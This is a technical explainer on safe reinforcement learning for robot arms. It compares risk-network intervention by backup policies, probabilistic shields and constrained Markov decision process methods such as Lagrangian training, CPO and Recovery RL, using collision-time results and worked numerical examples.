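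The size of that fall is uncertain because the results have no error bars. If the hazard rate is roughly constant, distinguishing 160.3 s from 116.3 s at the 95% confidence level would take about 75 recorded collisions per setting. Detecting the smaller fall in Human, from 72.3 s to 64.5 s, would take about 600 per setting.

In Human, correct prediction raises the time at $N=20$ from 72.3 s to more than 2,000 s, so nearly all the collisions come from not knowing where the hands will go. In Ball, at the same horizon, it raises the time only from 160.3 s to 164.7 s, because the arm often cannot dodge the next throw even when it is predicted correctly, at least with this backup policy.

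In the deterministic version of Ball with $N=30$, each successful check protects the arm for the next 3.1 s if the simulation is exact. A collision can therefore happen only after 30 checks in a row have failed, by which time the backup policy has been in sole control for 3 s. Collisions still happened every 181.6 s on average. A better evasive movement might have prevented them, but better prediction of the throws would not have.

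### Random actions against the backup policy alone

In Human, the arm is safest by a wide margin when the backup policy is always in control. Random actions with a check at $N=20$ led to a collision after 72.3 s on average, whereas the backup policy alone lasted more than 40,000 s.

Kiemel and colleagues do not discuss this comparison, but the refuge in Human may explain it. With permanent control, the backup policy can keep the arm there. In the test with random actions, it replaced only 4.5% of the actions, or about one every 2.2 s. It moved the arm away from a particular danger, then the random actions resumed and could bring the arm back within reach of the hands. Each return relied on a simulation of only one possible hand movement.

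In Ball the result is the reverse. The arm lasted 85.4 s under the backup policy alone, but 160.3 s when 93% of its actions were random and the backup policy supplied the rest. The runs with random actions began from states that were safe for 3 s instead of 2 s, but this cannot explain the difference because it should add only about a second to the mean.

This is probably because the check gives the arm more ways to escape, though that is again an inference. Suppose the backup policy is about to make a dodge that will end in a collision 1.5 s later. If it is in sole control, it carries on, because nothing simulates the outcome. With the check, the computer tries a new random action every 0.1 s and simulates what the backup policy could do afterwards. The arm takes the first action that leads to a successful dodge. Random actions are poor movements in themselves, but trying them helps the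 arm find a better position from which to evade.

This would also explain why the effect is absent at $N=5$, where the arm lasted only 64.1 s. A 0.6 s simulation often ends before the ball arrives, so it can't show whether a dodge is good or bad. A direct test would be to let the backup policy act alone but simulate several small variations of its action at each step. If the explanation is right, the arm should then last longer than 85.4 s without a random task policy.

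The training may have a further weakness. Each episode ends after 2 s, so the backup policy receives no reward for leaving the arm in a good position for later throws. Longer episodes might improve this, but Kiemel and colleagues do not report a comparison of episode lengths.

### The cost of judging actions by the backup policy

A check based on the backup policy can reject actions that would have been harmless. Suppose the task policy is about to swing the arm quickly past an obstacle. The arm would clear the obstacle if the task policy finished the movement, but might hit it if the backup policy took over halfway. The check simulates only the second case, so it blocks the action. Kim and colleagues identify this as a common source of excessive caution in methods that rely on a backup policy.

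Kim and colleagues compare model predictive shielding with gatekeeper, which also simulates later handovers to the backup policy. Gatekeeper looks for the longest period the task policy can stay in control while the backup policy still has a safe way out. They prove that gatekeeper leaves the task policy's action unchanged wherever model predictive shielding does, and possibly in other states too. However, gatekeeper needs more simulation, and the task policy's simulated actions must match those it will really take. This is harder to ensure during training, when the policy draws its actions at random and changes as it learns.

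A replacement action can also slow the task more than necessary, because the backup policy does not take the task into account. If a ball comes from the left, the arm could dodge towards its target or away from it, and the backup policy is not trained to favour either direction. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a planner instead chooses the movement. It searches for a short sequence of actions that makes progress on the task and passes only through states from which the backup policy could still keep the agent safe.

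Kiemel and colleagues suggest searching for a safe action close to the task policy's proposed action. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does this with a neural network that estimates how safe each action is. The method adjusts the proposed action in a fixed number of small steps to find one that the network rates as safe, and it uses the learned fallback policy only if this search fails. The safeguard is also active during training, so the task policy can learn to avoid unnecessary interventions.

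*SAFTER* (2026), which trains navigation policies with a check over a finite horizon, also reports strong performance when the safeguard is switched off after training. This suggests the policies learned movements from which the backup policy could recover. The safeguard is still needed, because even a policy that rarely needs help can meet a situation its training did not cover.

### Too slow to run on the robot

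The check must finish before the arm needs its next action. With $N=20$, the computer has 0.1 s in which to simulate 2.1 s of movement, including the physics, the collision checks and the backup policy's decisions. Kiemel and colleagues measured the computing time on an Intel i9-9900K, a desktop processor, as a percentage of the duration of the movement:

| Horizon | Space | Ball | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
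| $N=0$ | 38% | 27% | 57% |
| $N=1$ | 48% | 42% | 89% |
| $N=5$ | 119% | 119% | 205% |
| $N=20$ | 235% | 239% | 474% |
| $N=30$ | 303% | 290% | 673% |

Anything above 100% is too slow for a real robot. Of the horizons tested, only $N=0$ and $N=1$ were fast enough, but both leave too little time to evade. The check was already slower than real time at $N=5$, where each simulation covered only 0.6 s.

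With $N=20$, a processor about 2.4 times as fast could close this gap for a single simulation in Ball, and one nearly five times as fast could do so in Human. But because the environment is unpredictable, estimating the probability of a collision requires simulating many possible throws or hand movements for every proposed action. Fifty simulations in Human at $N=20$, run one after another on the original processor, would take about 24 s for each 0.1 s of movement. Kiemel and colleagues therefore ran the simulations in advance and used the results to train a risk network, which estimates the probability of a collision without running simulations while the robot moves.

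## How is the risk of an action estimated, and when should the robot be overridden?

While the robot is moving, the risk network estimates the risk of the proposed action in the current situation as a number between 0 and 1. If that number exceeds the risk threshold, the backup policy takes over.

### From simulated runs to a risk estimate

In the method of Kiemel and colleagues, each training example comes from one short run:

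1. The simulator picks a random state of the arm and the moving objects, as it did when training the backup policy.
2. It picks a random action and plays the next 0.1 s through.
3. The backup policy controls the arm for the following 20 steps, or 2 s.
4. The run receives the label $c=1$ if a collision happened at any point and $c=0$ if not.

The network learns to predict the label. For an output $\hat q$, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

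$$L=-c\,\ln\hat q-(1-c)\ln(1-\hat q).$$

Runs that start almost identically can end differently because the next throw or the target of a hand is random. If a share $p$ of them end in a collision and the network outputs $\hat q$, the average loss is $-p\ln\hat q-(1-p)\ln(1-\hat q)$, which is lowest at $\hat q=p$. A perfectly trained network would therefore output 0.03 where 3 out of 100 runs end in a collision. A single background simulation can't estimate this probability, because it allows or blocks the action based on one simulated throw.

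With $a_t^{T}$ for the action of the task policy, $a_t^{B}$ for that of the backup policy and $q_{\text{Th}}$ for the risk threshold, the decision rule is

$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_t^{T}&\text{if }\hat q(s_t,a_t^{T})\le q_{\text{Th}},\\[2pt] a_t^{B}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The backup policy replaces only the joint movements. If the task policy also controls something else, such as the speed at which the robot throws a ball, that part of the action goes ahead unchanged.

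The network estimates the risk of a collision within 2.1 s if the backup policy takes over after the proposed action. This estimate doesn't depend on what the task policy would do later, so the network doesn't need retraining while the task policy learns. Kiemel notes that real robots could also supply the training data, but only in a specially protected place, because collecting it means causing collisions.

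Generating a movement with a risk network took 8.6% to 18.6% of the movement's duration. On the same processor, a 20-step background simulation took 235% to 474% of the duration. The horizon no longer affects the computation time, because the network does the same amount of calculation however long the training runs were.

The effect on safety differs between the environments. The table compares random actions under a single background simulation with the nearly random actions of an untrained policy under a risk network.

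| Mean time until collision | Space | Ball | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background simulation, $N=20$ | >2,000 s | 160.3 s | 72.3 s |
| Risk network | 831.5 s | 78.4 s | 1,258.1 s |

In Space and Ball, the simulation computes the current obstacle's path exactly, while the network only approximates the result. In Human, where the hands are hard to predict, the network benefits from training on many possible hand movements. Part of its lead may come from intervening more often. The simulation replaced 4.5% of random actions in Human, while the network replaced 6.5% or 7.5% at the start of training with the thresholds that Kiemel and colleagues chose for a reaching task.

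### Four versions of the estimate

Kiemel and colleagues tested four versions, which differ in the information that the network receives.

| Version | Arm | Moving objects |
|---|---|---|
| State and action | Current state and proposed action | Current state |
| Current state | Current state | Current state |
| Next arm state | State after the proposed action | Current state |
| Full forecast | State after the proposed action | Predicted next state |

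The current-state version did much worse than the others because it ignores the proposed action. Suppose the arm is resting well away from a ball's path and the task policy proposes swinging into that path. The current state is harmless, so the robot takes the action. The risk estimate rises only at the next step, when the arm is already moving toward the path.

The next-arm-state version avoids this delay. The computer can calculate the arm's next state from the proposed action, but this version treats the objects as if they stood still in the meantime. A ball flying at 5 m/s covers half a metre in 0.1 s, while a hand moving at 1 m/s covers 10 cm. This may be why the next-arm-state version came second in Human, whereas the state-and-action version came second in Space and Ball.

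The full forecast gave the longest mean time until collision in all three environments when the versions replaced the same share of actions. However, Kiemel and colleagues assumed that the moving objects' next state could be predicted accurately, which is realistic for orbits and for a ball in flight. For a hand, they suggest a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, but its errors would reduce the advantage by an unknown amount. The forecast versions also assess only the state at the end of the step, so they do not explicitly account for a collision during the step. The state-and-action version needs no forecast, and Kiemel used it for the experiment with the real arm.

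### Setting the risk threshold

A risk network can raise a false alarm, which replaces a harmless action and delays the task, or miss a danger, which lets a risky action through and may cause a collision. The next check comes 0.1 s later and may still be in time to prevent the collision. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed dangers.

A made-up example shows how the two errors trade off. Out of 10,000 proposed actions, about 17 minutes of work, 100 are dangerous.

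| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions replaced | 95 | 80 |
| Dangers missed | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless actions replaced | 495 | 99 |
| Action adjustment rate | 5.9% | 1.8% |

Because harmless actions are so much more common, most interventions are false alarms at either setting. The action adjustment rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the network's quality. Comparing two networks fairly requires measuring the mean time until collision at the same adjustment rate, as Kiemel and colleagues did for the four versions.

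At a threshold of 1, no action is replaced, and at 0 the backup policy is always in control. Between these extremes, the mean time until collision rose roughly exponentially with the adjustment rate in Space and Human. In Ball it levelled off, which Kiemel links to the 85.4 s that the backup policy achieved on its own. Once the backup policy controls nearly every step, a stricter threshold has almost no further effect. In Ball, the arm lasted longer with occasional interventions by the background simulation than under the backup policy alone, so a more accurate risk network might do better at a moderate threshold than at the strictest one.

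A strict threshold also restricts where the robot goes. Kiemel plotted the path of the last part of the arm during 1,000 s of random actions in Space:

| Action adjustment rate | Area explored |
|---|---|
| 0% | Even coverage, but the path runs through the table |
| 14% | Still fairly even, and clear of the table |
| 35% | One corner no longer reached |
| 68% | Much smaller area |

Kiemel considers 14% a reasonable compromise. At 35%, a task policy would be unlikely to learn to reach a target in the missing corner, even if a careful movement could get there safely.

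A fixed threshold doesn't keep the adjustment rate constant, because a trained policy proposes different actions from an untrained one. While the arm learned a reaching task with the state-and-action version, the adjustment rate fell from 14.0% to 9.1% at one fixed threshold in Space and rose from 6.5% to 10.0% at one in Human.

The network is fast enough to check several alternative actions before the backup policy takes over. But Kiemel warns that repeated checks increase the probability of a classification error. If the network misses 5% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, it has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one of ten dangerous proposals.

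### Is the output a probability?

Kiemel describes the risk estimate as the probability of a safety violation. Cross-entropy training produces this probability only if collisions are as frequent in the training data as in the simulated runs. But most runs end without a collision, so the training procedure oversamples those with one. It also gives them a higher weight in the loss, because a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm.

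If the two measures together make each collision count $w$ times, the output that minimises the loss is no longer $p$ but

$$\hat q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

With $w=10$, a true risk of 2% appears as

$$\frac{10\times0.02}{10\times0.02+0.98}\approx 17\%.$$

The factor of ten is only an illustration, since Kiemel does not state how strongly the training favours collisions. With this factor, a threshold of 5% on the output would trigger an intervention at a true risk of about 0.5%. Anyone who knows the factor can undo the distortion:

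$$p=\frac{\hat q}{\hat q+w(1-\hat q)}.$$

The inflated risk estimates do little harm in the experiments of Kiemel and colleagues, because the inflation doesn't change the order of the actions and the team set its thresholds to obtain a certain adjustment rate rather than a probability of danger. The inflation becomes a problem if an operator reads a threshold of 5% as a guarantee that at most one in twenty accepted actions leads to danger. The robot would then be more cautious than intended, and the operator would not know by how much.

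Correcting for $w$ does not remove the network's ordinary errors. A calibration test can measure them by grouping new runs by estimated risk and counting the collisions in each group. Collisions must occur at their natural rate in these runs. Of 10,000 runs with an estimated risk of 1%, about 100 should end in a collision. If 200 do, the true risk in that group is about twice the estimate. Kiemel's description of the training includes neither this test nor a correction for $w$.

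Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, can set the threshold without a calibrated probability. For example, an engineer could set aside 999 runs that ended in a collision, sort them by estimated risk and place the threshold just below the tenth-lowest estimate. A new run of the same kind that is going to end in a collision then has at most a 1% chance of passing the check. The method uses only the order of the estimates, so it still works if they are inflated.

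The guarantee requires the new run to come from the same distribution as the old ones. If the old runs started in random states, the guarantee doesn't necessarily hold for a robot that keeps reaching towards a person. A calibration test on random states has the same problem, so the test runs should come from the task the robot will do.

### When even the safest action is risky

A fixed risk limit causes problems when no action can meet it. If a ball is already close and the safest available action carries a risk of 8%, a limit of 5% blocks everything the task policy could propose. The arm still moves, because under Kiemel's rule the robot carries out the backup policy's action without checking it against the limit.

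Replacing the proposed action with the backup action may reduce the risk very little. If the proposed action carries a risk of 9% and the backup action 8%, the robot gives up progress on its task for a reduction of one percentage point. The backup action can even be riskier, because the backup policy is not perfect. With the state-and-action version, the computer could check for this by running the network again on the backup action.

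Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, judge each action relative to the safest alternative. Their shield uses a model of the surroundings to calculate $v(a)$, the lowest probability of a safety violation that is still achievable after action $a$. The action passes if

$$\delta\,v(a)\le\min_{a'}v(a').$$

The rule allows only the safest actions at $\delta=1$ and every action at $\delta=0$. At $\delta=0.8$, an action may carry up to 1.25 times the lowest available risk. Another relative rule allows a fixed margin above the safest action's risk, for example two percentage points.

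| Safest action | Proposed action | Fixed limit of 5% | Margin of 2 points | Ratio, $\delta=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| 8% | 9% | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| 8% | 15% | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 50% | 51% | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| 50% | 60% | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |

Relative rules always leave the robot at least one action, and they intervene only where a clearly safer alternative exists. But they also allow an action with a 51% risk when the safest action has a risk of 50%. This is sensible when choosing between two bad options, but it doesn't limit how dangerous the situation may become. The ratio rule is also strictest where the robot is safest. If a risk-free action exists, the rule blocks even a risk of one in a million, yet in the worst state in the table it allows ten additional percentage points of risk.

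Calibration matters more for relative rules than for a fixed limit. With collisions weighted tenfold, true risks of 8% and 9% appear as about 46.5% and 49.7%. The gap grows from 1 point to 3.2, so a two-point margin now blocks the 9% action. Near a true risk of 50%, a one-point gap instead shrinks to 0.3 points, so no single adjustment of the margin can correct both cases.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in their review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a combination of the two approaches. The shield applies a fixed limit, and if no action meets it, the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement. They add that a shield can tighten its threshold as the robot nears dangerous regions and relax it as the robot becomes more skilled. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) has no sharp cut-off. It uses noisy sensor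 readings to make the original policy safer instead of rejecting individual actions.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. They first learned from observation how the ghosts tend to move, then calculated the risks over the next ten steps. The shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% with one ghost, from 4% to 40% with two and from 1% to 7% with three. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the player won no games with or without the shield. The researchers explain that ten steps are too few to keep the player from being surrounded by three or four ghosts. A relative rule doesn't help, because all the remaining actions may be bad by the time the risk appears within those ten steps.

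They also loosened the shield whenever the player stopped making progress and restored it afterwards. That is reasonable in a game, but a robot arm with the same rule would take more risks when a person was blocking its work.

### Risks that add up from one action to the next

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk, even when the estimates are perfectly calibrated. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps. At each step, the robot can choose action A, which is safe, or action B, which has a 10% chance of leading to a bad state. The total risk over the four steps must not exceed 10%.

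A shield that looks at one action at a time can allow B, because the robot could choose A from then on and stay within the limit. But the same reasoning applies at the next step too. A policy that chooses B all four times ends up with a risk of

$$1-0.9^4\approx34\%.$$

The risk network also estimates each action's risk as if the backup policy were about to take over. But if the action passes, the task policy stays in control and may take another risk 0.1 s later. The estimates for successive steps also overlap, because the same ball can contribute to twenty of them. Multiplying the threshold by the number of steps therefore doesn't give the hourly risk either.

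Jansen and colleagues discuss a stricter alternative, which is to assume the worst possible choices after the current action. This gives a guarantee, but it may be too restrictive or leave the robot with no permitted action.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks the risk already taken. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest achievable risk from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the lowest achievable risk after taking action $a$ in that state. The difference $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is the extra risk that the action adds. One of the paper's shields sums these differences, each weighted by the probability of getting that far, and stops allowing risky actions when the sum would exceed the budget. In the four-step chain, the first B uses up the whole 10% budget, so the shield blocks every later B.

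This account still misses risks in situations that did not arise. For example, a ball might come from the left or the right with equal probability, while the total risk must not exceed 50%. A policy under which the robot is hit only by balls from one side meets the limit, but a policy under which it is hit from either side has a risk of 100%. When a ball comes from the left, the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done about one from the right. If the shield allows the fatal action in both cases, it lets the second kind of policy break the limit. If it blocks the action in either case, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. Heck and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that, for limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can guarantee the limit in every environment without interfering with some acceptable policies.

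Their solution is to decide in advance which risks the shield will allow, for instance only the one from the left. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions and adds others after each episode, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. The table shows two of their simulated tests with an agent trained without regard to safety. The additive shield allows actions whose risk is within a fixed margin of the safest action's risk.

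| | No shield | Additive shield | Shield with memory | Safest actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drone delivery, limit 20%** | | | | |
| Probability of failure | 24.0% | 24.0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Actions allowed | All | Practically all | 53.8% | 20.7% |
| **Power management, limit 1%** | | | | |
| Probability of failure | 47.9% | 47.9% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Actions allowed | All | Practically all | 79.0% | 77.1% |

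The additive shield made no difference in either test, although in other tests it blocked as much as the strictest shield. The shield with memory stayed within the limit in both tests, but it gave the agent much more freedom only in the drone task.

These guarantees require a complete model with known probabilities. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall) also gives strict guarantees, including during learning, when the safety-relevant behaviour of the surroundings is known. The largest model that Heck and colleagues tested had about 87,000 states. A robot arm has a continuous range of positions, speeds and accelerations for each of its seven joints, and nobody has exact probabilities for a person's next movement. A risk network works without such a model, but its threshold has no fixed relation to the total risk, so the operator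 has to measure how often collisions happen at a given threshold and adjust it.

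## How does risk-based intervention differ from a constrained Markov decision process?

With risk-based intervention, the operator sets a risk threshold and learns the resulting collision rate only by measuring it. In a constrained Markov decision process, the more common approach in safe reinforcement learning, the operator first specifies how many collisions are acceptable, and the algorithm searches for the most productive policy within that limit.

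### A limit on the expected cost

The mathematical form of this approach is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which the standard reference is Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). A CMDP adds a cost function $C$ to the five parts of an ordinary Markov decision process and asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma_C^{\,t}\,C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\le d,$$

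where $d$ is the limit and $\gamma_C$ is a separate discount factor for costs. For a robot arm, the cost can be 1 at a step with a collision and 0 otherwise. If a collision ends the episode and later costs count in full, the expected total cost equals the probability of a collision per episode. A limit of $d=0.05$ then allows one collision in twenty episodes. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use this equivalence to turn a limit on the probability of failure into a CMDP. If episodes continued after a collision, the same limit would also permit a policy that has five collisions in one episode out of a hundred.

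The best policy a CMDP permits often takes as much risk as the limit allows. Suppose an arm can take a fast route, which reaches 12 targets per episode and leads to a collision in 20% of episodes, or a slow route, which reaches 10 targets and leads to a collision in 2%. With a collision limit of $d=0.05$, the best policy takes the fast route in one episode out of six, so it collides in exactly 5% of episodes and reaches 10.3 targets on average. Always taking the slow route would be safer, but a CMDP does not reward staying below the limit.

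### Putting a price on collisions

The usual way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which merges the reward and the cost into one objective. With $J_R$ for the expected return, $J_C$ for the expected total cost and a price $\lambda\ge0$ for each unit of cost, the objective is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

The right price is unknown at the start, so the algorithm adjusts it during training:

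1. The robot runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm changes the policy to increase the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
3. It raises $\lambda$ if the average cost $\hat J_C$ was above the limit and lowers it otherwise, with a step size $\alpha$: $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha(\hat J_C-d)\big)$.
4. It returns to the first step with the new policy and the new price.

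In the example with two routes, the fast route has a value of $12-0.2\lambda$ and the slow one $10-0.02\lambda$, so the slow route is better once $\lambda$ exceeds 11.1. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 10, and the policy always switches to the better route at once. Each batch on the fast route raises $\lambda$ by 1.5, so the arm takes that route for eight batches before it switches. At 100 episodes per batch, about 160 collisions occur in that time. Each batch on the slow route lowers $\lambda$ by 0.3, and after a few batches the fast route is better again. From then on, the arm repeats a cycle of one fast batch and five slow ones. The collision rate averages exactly 5% over the cycle, but it is 20% in the fast batch and 2% in each slow one.

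Real policies change more gradually, but the example shows two weaknesses. The penalty for collisions rises only after collisions have happened, and the policy may swing back and forth across the limit. Wagener and colleagues attribute the numerical instability of such methods to the search for a balance point between two quantities that are adjusted simultaneously. A later variant, the PID-Lagrangian method, sets the penalty with a controller of the kind used in thermostats and motors. The controller dampens the swings by reacting to the current violation, its accumulated total and its trend.

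### Smaller changes to the policy

Achiam and colleagues took a different route in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), usually shortened to CPO. The algorithm tries to keep every intermediate policy within the limit by changing the policy only a little at a time. As *TRC* (2023) sets out, each update from the current policy $\pi_k$ to a new policy $\pi$ solves a small problem of its own. With $d$ as the limit on the total discounted cost, it reads

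$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E\big[A_R(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\text{KL}}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The advantage $A_R(s,a)$ measures how much more return an action brings than the current policy's average choice in the same state, and $A_C(s,a)$ does the same for cost. The last condition limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. This limit is there because the estimates come from states the old policy visited and become unreliable if the new policy behaves very differently.

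According to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), CPO bounds the worst-case constraint violation at each update. The bound allows some violation, and it applies to the average cost of a policy, not to individual actions. It is also approximate in practice, because the update with the full theoretical guarantee takes steps too small to be useful. Kiemel adds that CPO requires second-order derivatives, which can be hard to compute.

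A random policy usually starts far outside the limit. In the Human environment, random actions led to a collision after 3.4 s on average. Assuming a constant hazard rate, about nine in ten eight-second episodes would include a collision. *CSPO* (2026) describes C-TRPO, a 2025 successor of CPO, as switching to a recovery step when the current policy is unsafe, which reduces the cost and ignores the reward. This step changes the network's parameters between batches of episodes, so it cannot move an arm out of the way of a ball that is already in the air.

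*TRC* replaces the average cost with the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 10%. This accounts for rare episodes with very high energy use or wear, but it changes little for collisions that end the episode. If each collision has a cost of 1 and 5% of episodes end in one, the worst 10% have an average undiscounted cost of 0.5, so limiting that average to 0.5 is the same as limiting collisions to 5% of all episodes.

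### Limits on every step

All of these methods limit a cumulative cost, the sum over an episode. That form suits quantities that no single action exhausts. Kiemel's example is a mobile robot whose total energy consumption must not exceed the capacity of its battery. An instantaneous constraint instead has to hold at every transition:

$$C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\le c\qquad\text{for all } t.$$

The instantaneous form also belongs to the CMDP family, and Kiemel and colleagues place their own method there. A cost of 1 at the moment of impact comes too late to be suitable, because an action several steps earlier may have made the collision inevitable. They therefore interpret the cost of a transition as the risk that it causes a collision later. If the estimated risk $\hat q(s,a)$ serves as the cost and the risk threshold as the limit $c$, intervention is a way to enforce an instantaneous constraint.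 Risk-based intervention thus limits the risk of each action, whereas what most people mean by a CMDP limits the expected total cost.

How strictly a constraint holds is a separate matter. Hard, probabilistic and soft constraints occur in both forms:

| | Cumulative | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard** | The battery never runs empty | No joint ever exceeds its speed limit |
| **Probabilistic** | At most 5% of episodes end in a collision, with a proof | No action carries more than a 1% risk, with a proof |
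| **Soft** | Lagrangian training towards a limit of 5% | A risk network with a threshold of 5% |

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, classify constrained reinforcement learning as a soft method because the behaviour it produces has no formal guarantees. Intervention based on a risk network is also soft, since its risk estimates can be wrong. Replacing dangerous actions is therefore not necessarily stricter than training against a cost limit.

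### Neither limit implies the other

A made-up example with two policies shows how far the two kinds of limit can disagree. Both policies take 80 actions per eight-second episode.

The "shortcut" policy works safely in 19 out of 20 episodes. In the other, the target lies behind a person's forearm, and the policy swings the arm straight into it. The collision is certain in that episode, but the policy averages 0.05 collisions per episode, so it meets a limit of $d=0.05$.

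The "steady" policy never does anything obviously dangerous. Each of its actions carries an immediate risk of 1%, independent of the others, perhaps because it always works a little too close to the person. The probability of a collision per episode is

$$1-0.99^{80}\approx55\%.$$

| | Shortcut policy | Steady policy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of a single action | 100% | 1% |
| Probability of a collision per episode | 5% | 55% |
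| Expected-cost limit of 0.05 | Met | Exceeded elevenfold |
| Risk threshold of 10% | Fatal action blocked | All actions pass |

A per-action check would stop the shortcut policy, provided that the risk estimate is right and the backup policy can still avoid the hazard. It would not stop the steady policy. To keep 80 independent risks within a total of 5%, the threshold on each would have to be about 0.064%. A risk network can hardly estimate such small risks accurately unless its training data contain many thousands of similar situations.

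The cost limit rules out the steady policy but allows the shortcut. A person at the table would probably object to the shortcut, since the arm hits them every time they reach in front of a target. A CMDP can exclude this behaviour only if the operator sets a much lower limit or a separate one for such situations.

### What each approach needs and when it starts to protect

| | Limit on expected cost | Risk-based intervention |
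|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Average cost per episode | Estimated risk of each action |
| When protection starts | Once training has reduced the cost | With the task policy's first action |
| Needed beforehand | A cost signal and a limit | A backup policy and a way to estimate risk |
| If no policy can avoid all risk | A limit of zero has no solution | The backup policy acts, whatever its own risk |
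| For a new task | The policy learns safety again | Backup policy and risk estimate stay the same |

The main advantage of a CMDP is that it requires little preparation. The robot has to detect collisions and someone has to choose $d$, but nobody has to design an evasive movement or predict where a hand will go. The algorithm also evaluates the task policy on that policy's own behaviour, so it does not forbid a quick movement past an obstacle merely because switching to a backup policy halfway through would be unsafe.

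Intervention protects the robot as soon as the task policy starts acting, but only because the backup policy and the risk network have already learned from simulated crashes. This is a good trade-off if the simulator is realistic. The Lagrangian method can also use a simulator, but it has to repeat the crashes for every new task.

### When no policy can meet the limit

With $d=0$, a CMDP requires that collisions never happen. No known policy achieves this in Ball, where the next throw is unknown. The best result there came from random actions with a background simulation of 20 steps, which lasted 160.3 s. At a constant hazard rate, this means a collision in about 5% of eight-second episodes, so none of the tested controllers would meet even a 1% limit.

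If no policy can meet the limit $d$, the Lagrangian method keeps running without reporting an error. The measured cost stays above $d$, so $\lambda$ keeps rising after every batch. The reward matters less and less, and the policy eventually does nothing but evade. In Human, a limit close to zero can be met, but the solution may be to stay in the refuge beyond the person's reach.

When the desired level of safety is unattainable, risk-based intervention keeps running, and the robot goes on working at a level of risk that no one fixed in advance. This is more useful than a policy that has given up its task, but it hides the fact that the robot can't meet the desired level of safety.

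Discounting can hide it as well. Suppose the arm in Ball follows the backup policy alone, with its mean time until collision of 85.4 s. The risk per step is then $h\approx0.00117$. If a collision ends the run, the expected discounted cost is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_C^{\,t}(1-h)^t\,h=\frac{h}{1-\gamma_C(1-h)}.$$

Without discounting ($\gamma_C=1$), the expected cost is 1, because a collision is certain eventually. With $\gamma_C=0.99$ it is about 0.10, because a collision after ten seconds counts for only 37% of its full cost and one after a minute for 0.2%. A policy that is certain to collide therefore meets a limit of $d=0.11$. When no state is permanently safe, a CMDP whose episodes never end has a solution only because discounting gives later collisions so little weight. An operator who reads $d$ as the probability of ever hitting someone would greatly underestimate that probability,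 which is 1 in this example.

### Recovery RL

Some methods start from a CMDP and solve it by intervention. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) limits the discounted probability of a violation and uses two policies. The task policy optimizes only the reward, while the recovery policy acts as a backup policy and takes over when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

The difference from the method of Kiemel and colleagues lies in the risk estimate. Thananjeyan and colleagues train a network to satisfy

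$$Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. The estimate refers to $\pi$, the combination of task policy and recovery policy that actually controls the robot. It therefore answers the question that matters in operation, which is how likely a violation is if the robot carries on as usual. But the answer changes whenever the task policy learns something, so the network has to keep up with it. Kiemel's risk network does not have this problem, because its estimates do not depend on the task policy.

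The discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ replaces a fixed horizon. At $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=1$, the network estimates the probability of any future violation. In Ball this would be close to 1 for every action, so a threshold could not separate good actions from bad ones. A lower value makes the estimate useful by giving less weight to distant collisions.

Thananjeyan and colleagues collected examples of violations before training, for instance by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. They then compared their method with five others, including the Lagrangian method, that build safety into the objective or the reward. Four of these five used the same kind of risk network, trained in advance on the same data. The comparison therefore shows fairly directly whether a risk estimate is better used to replace actions or to change what the task policy learns.

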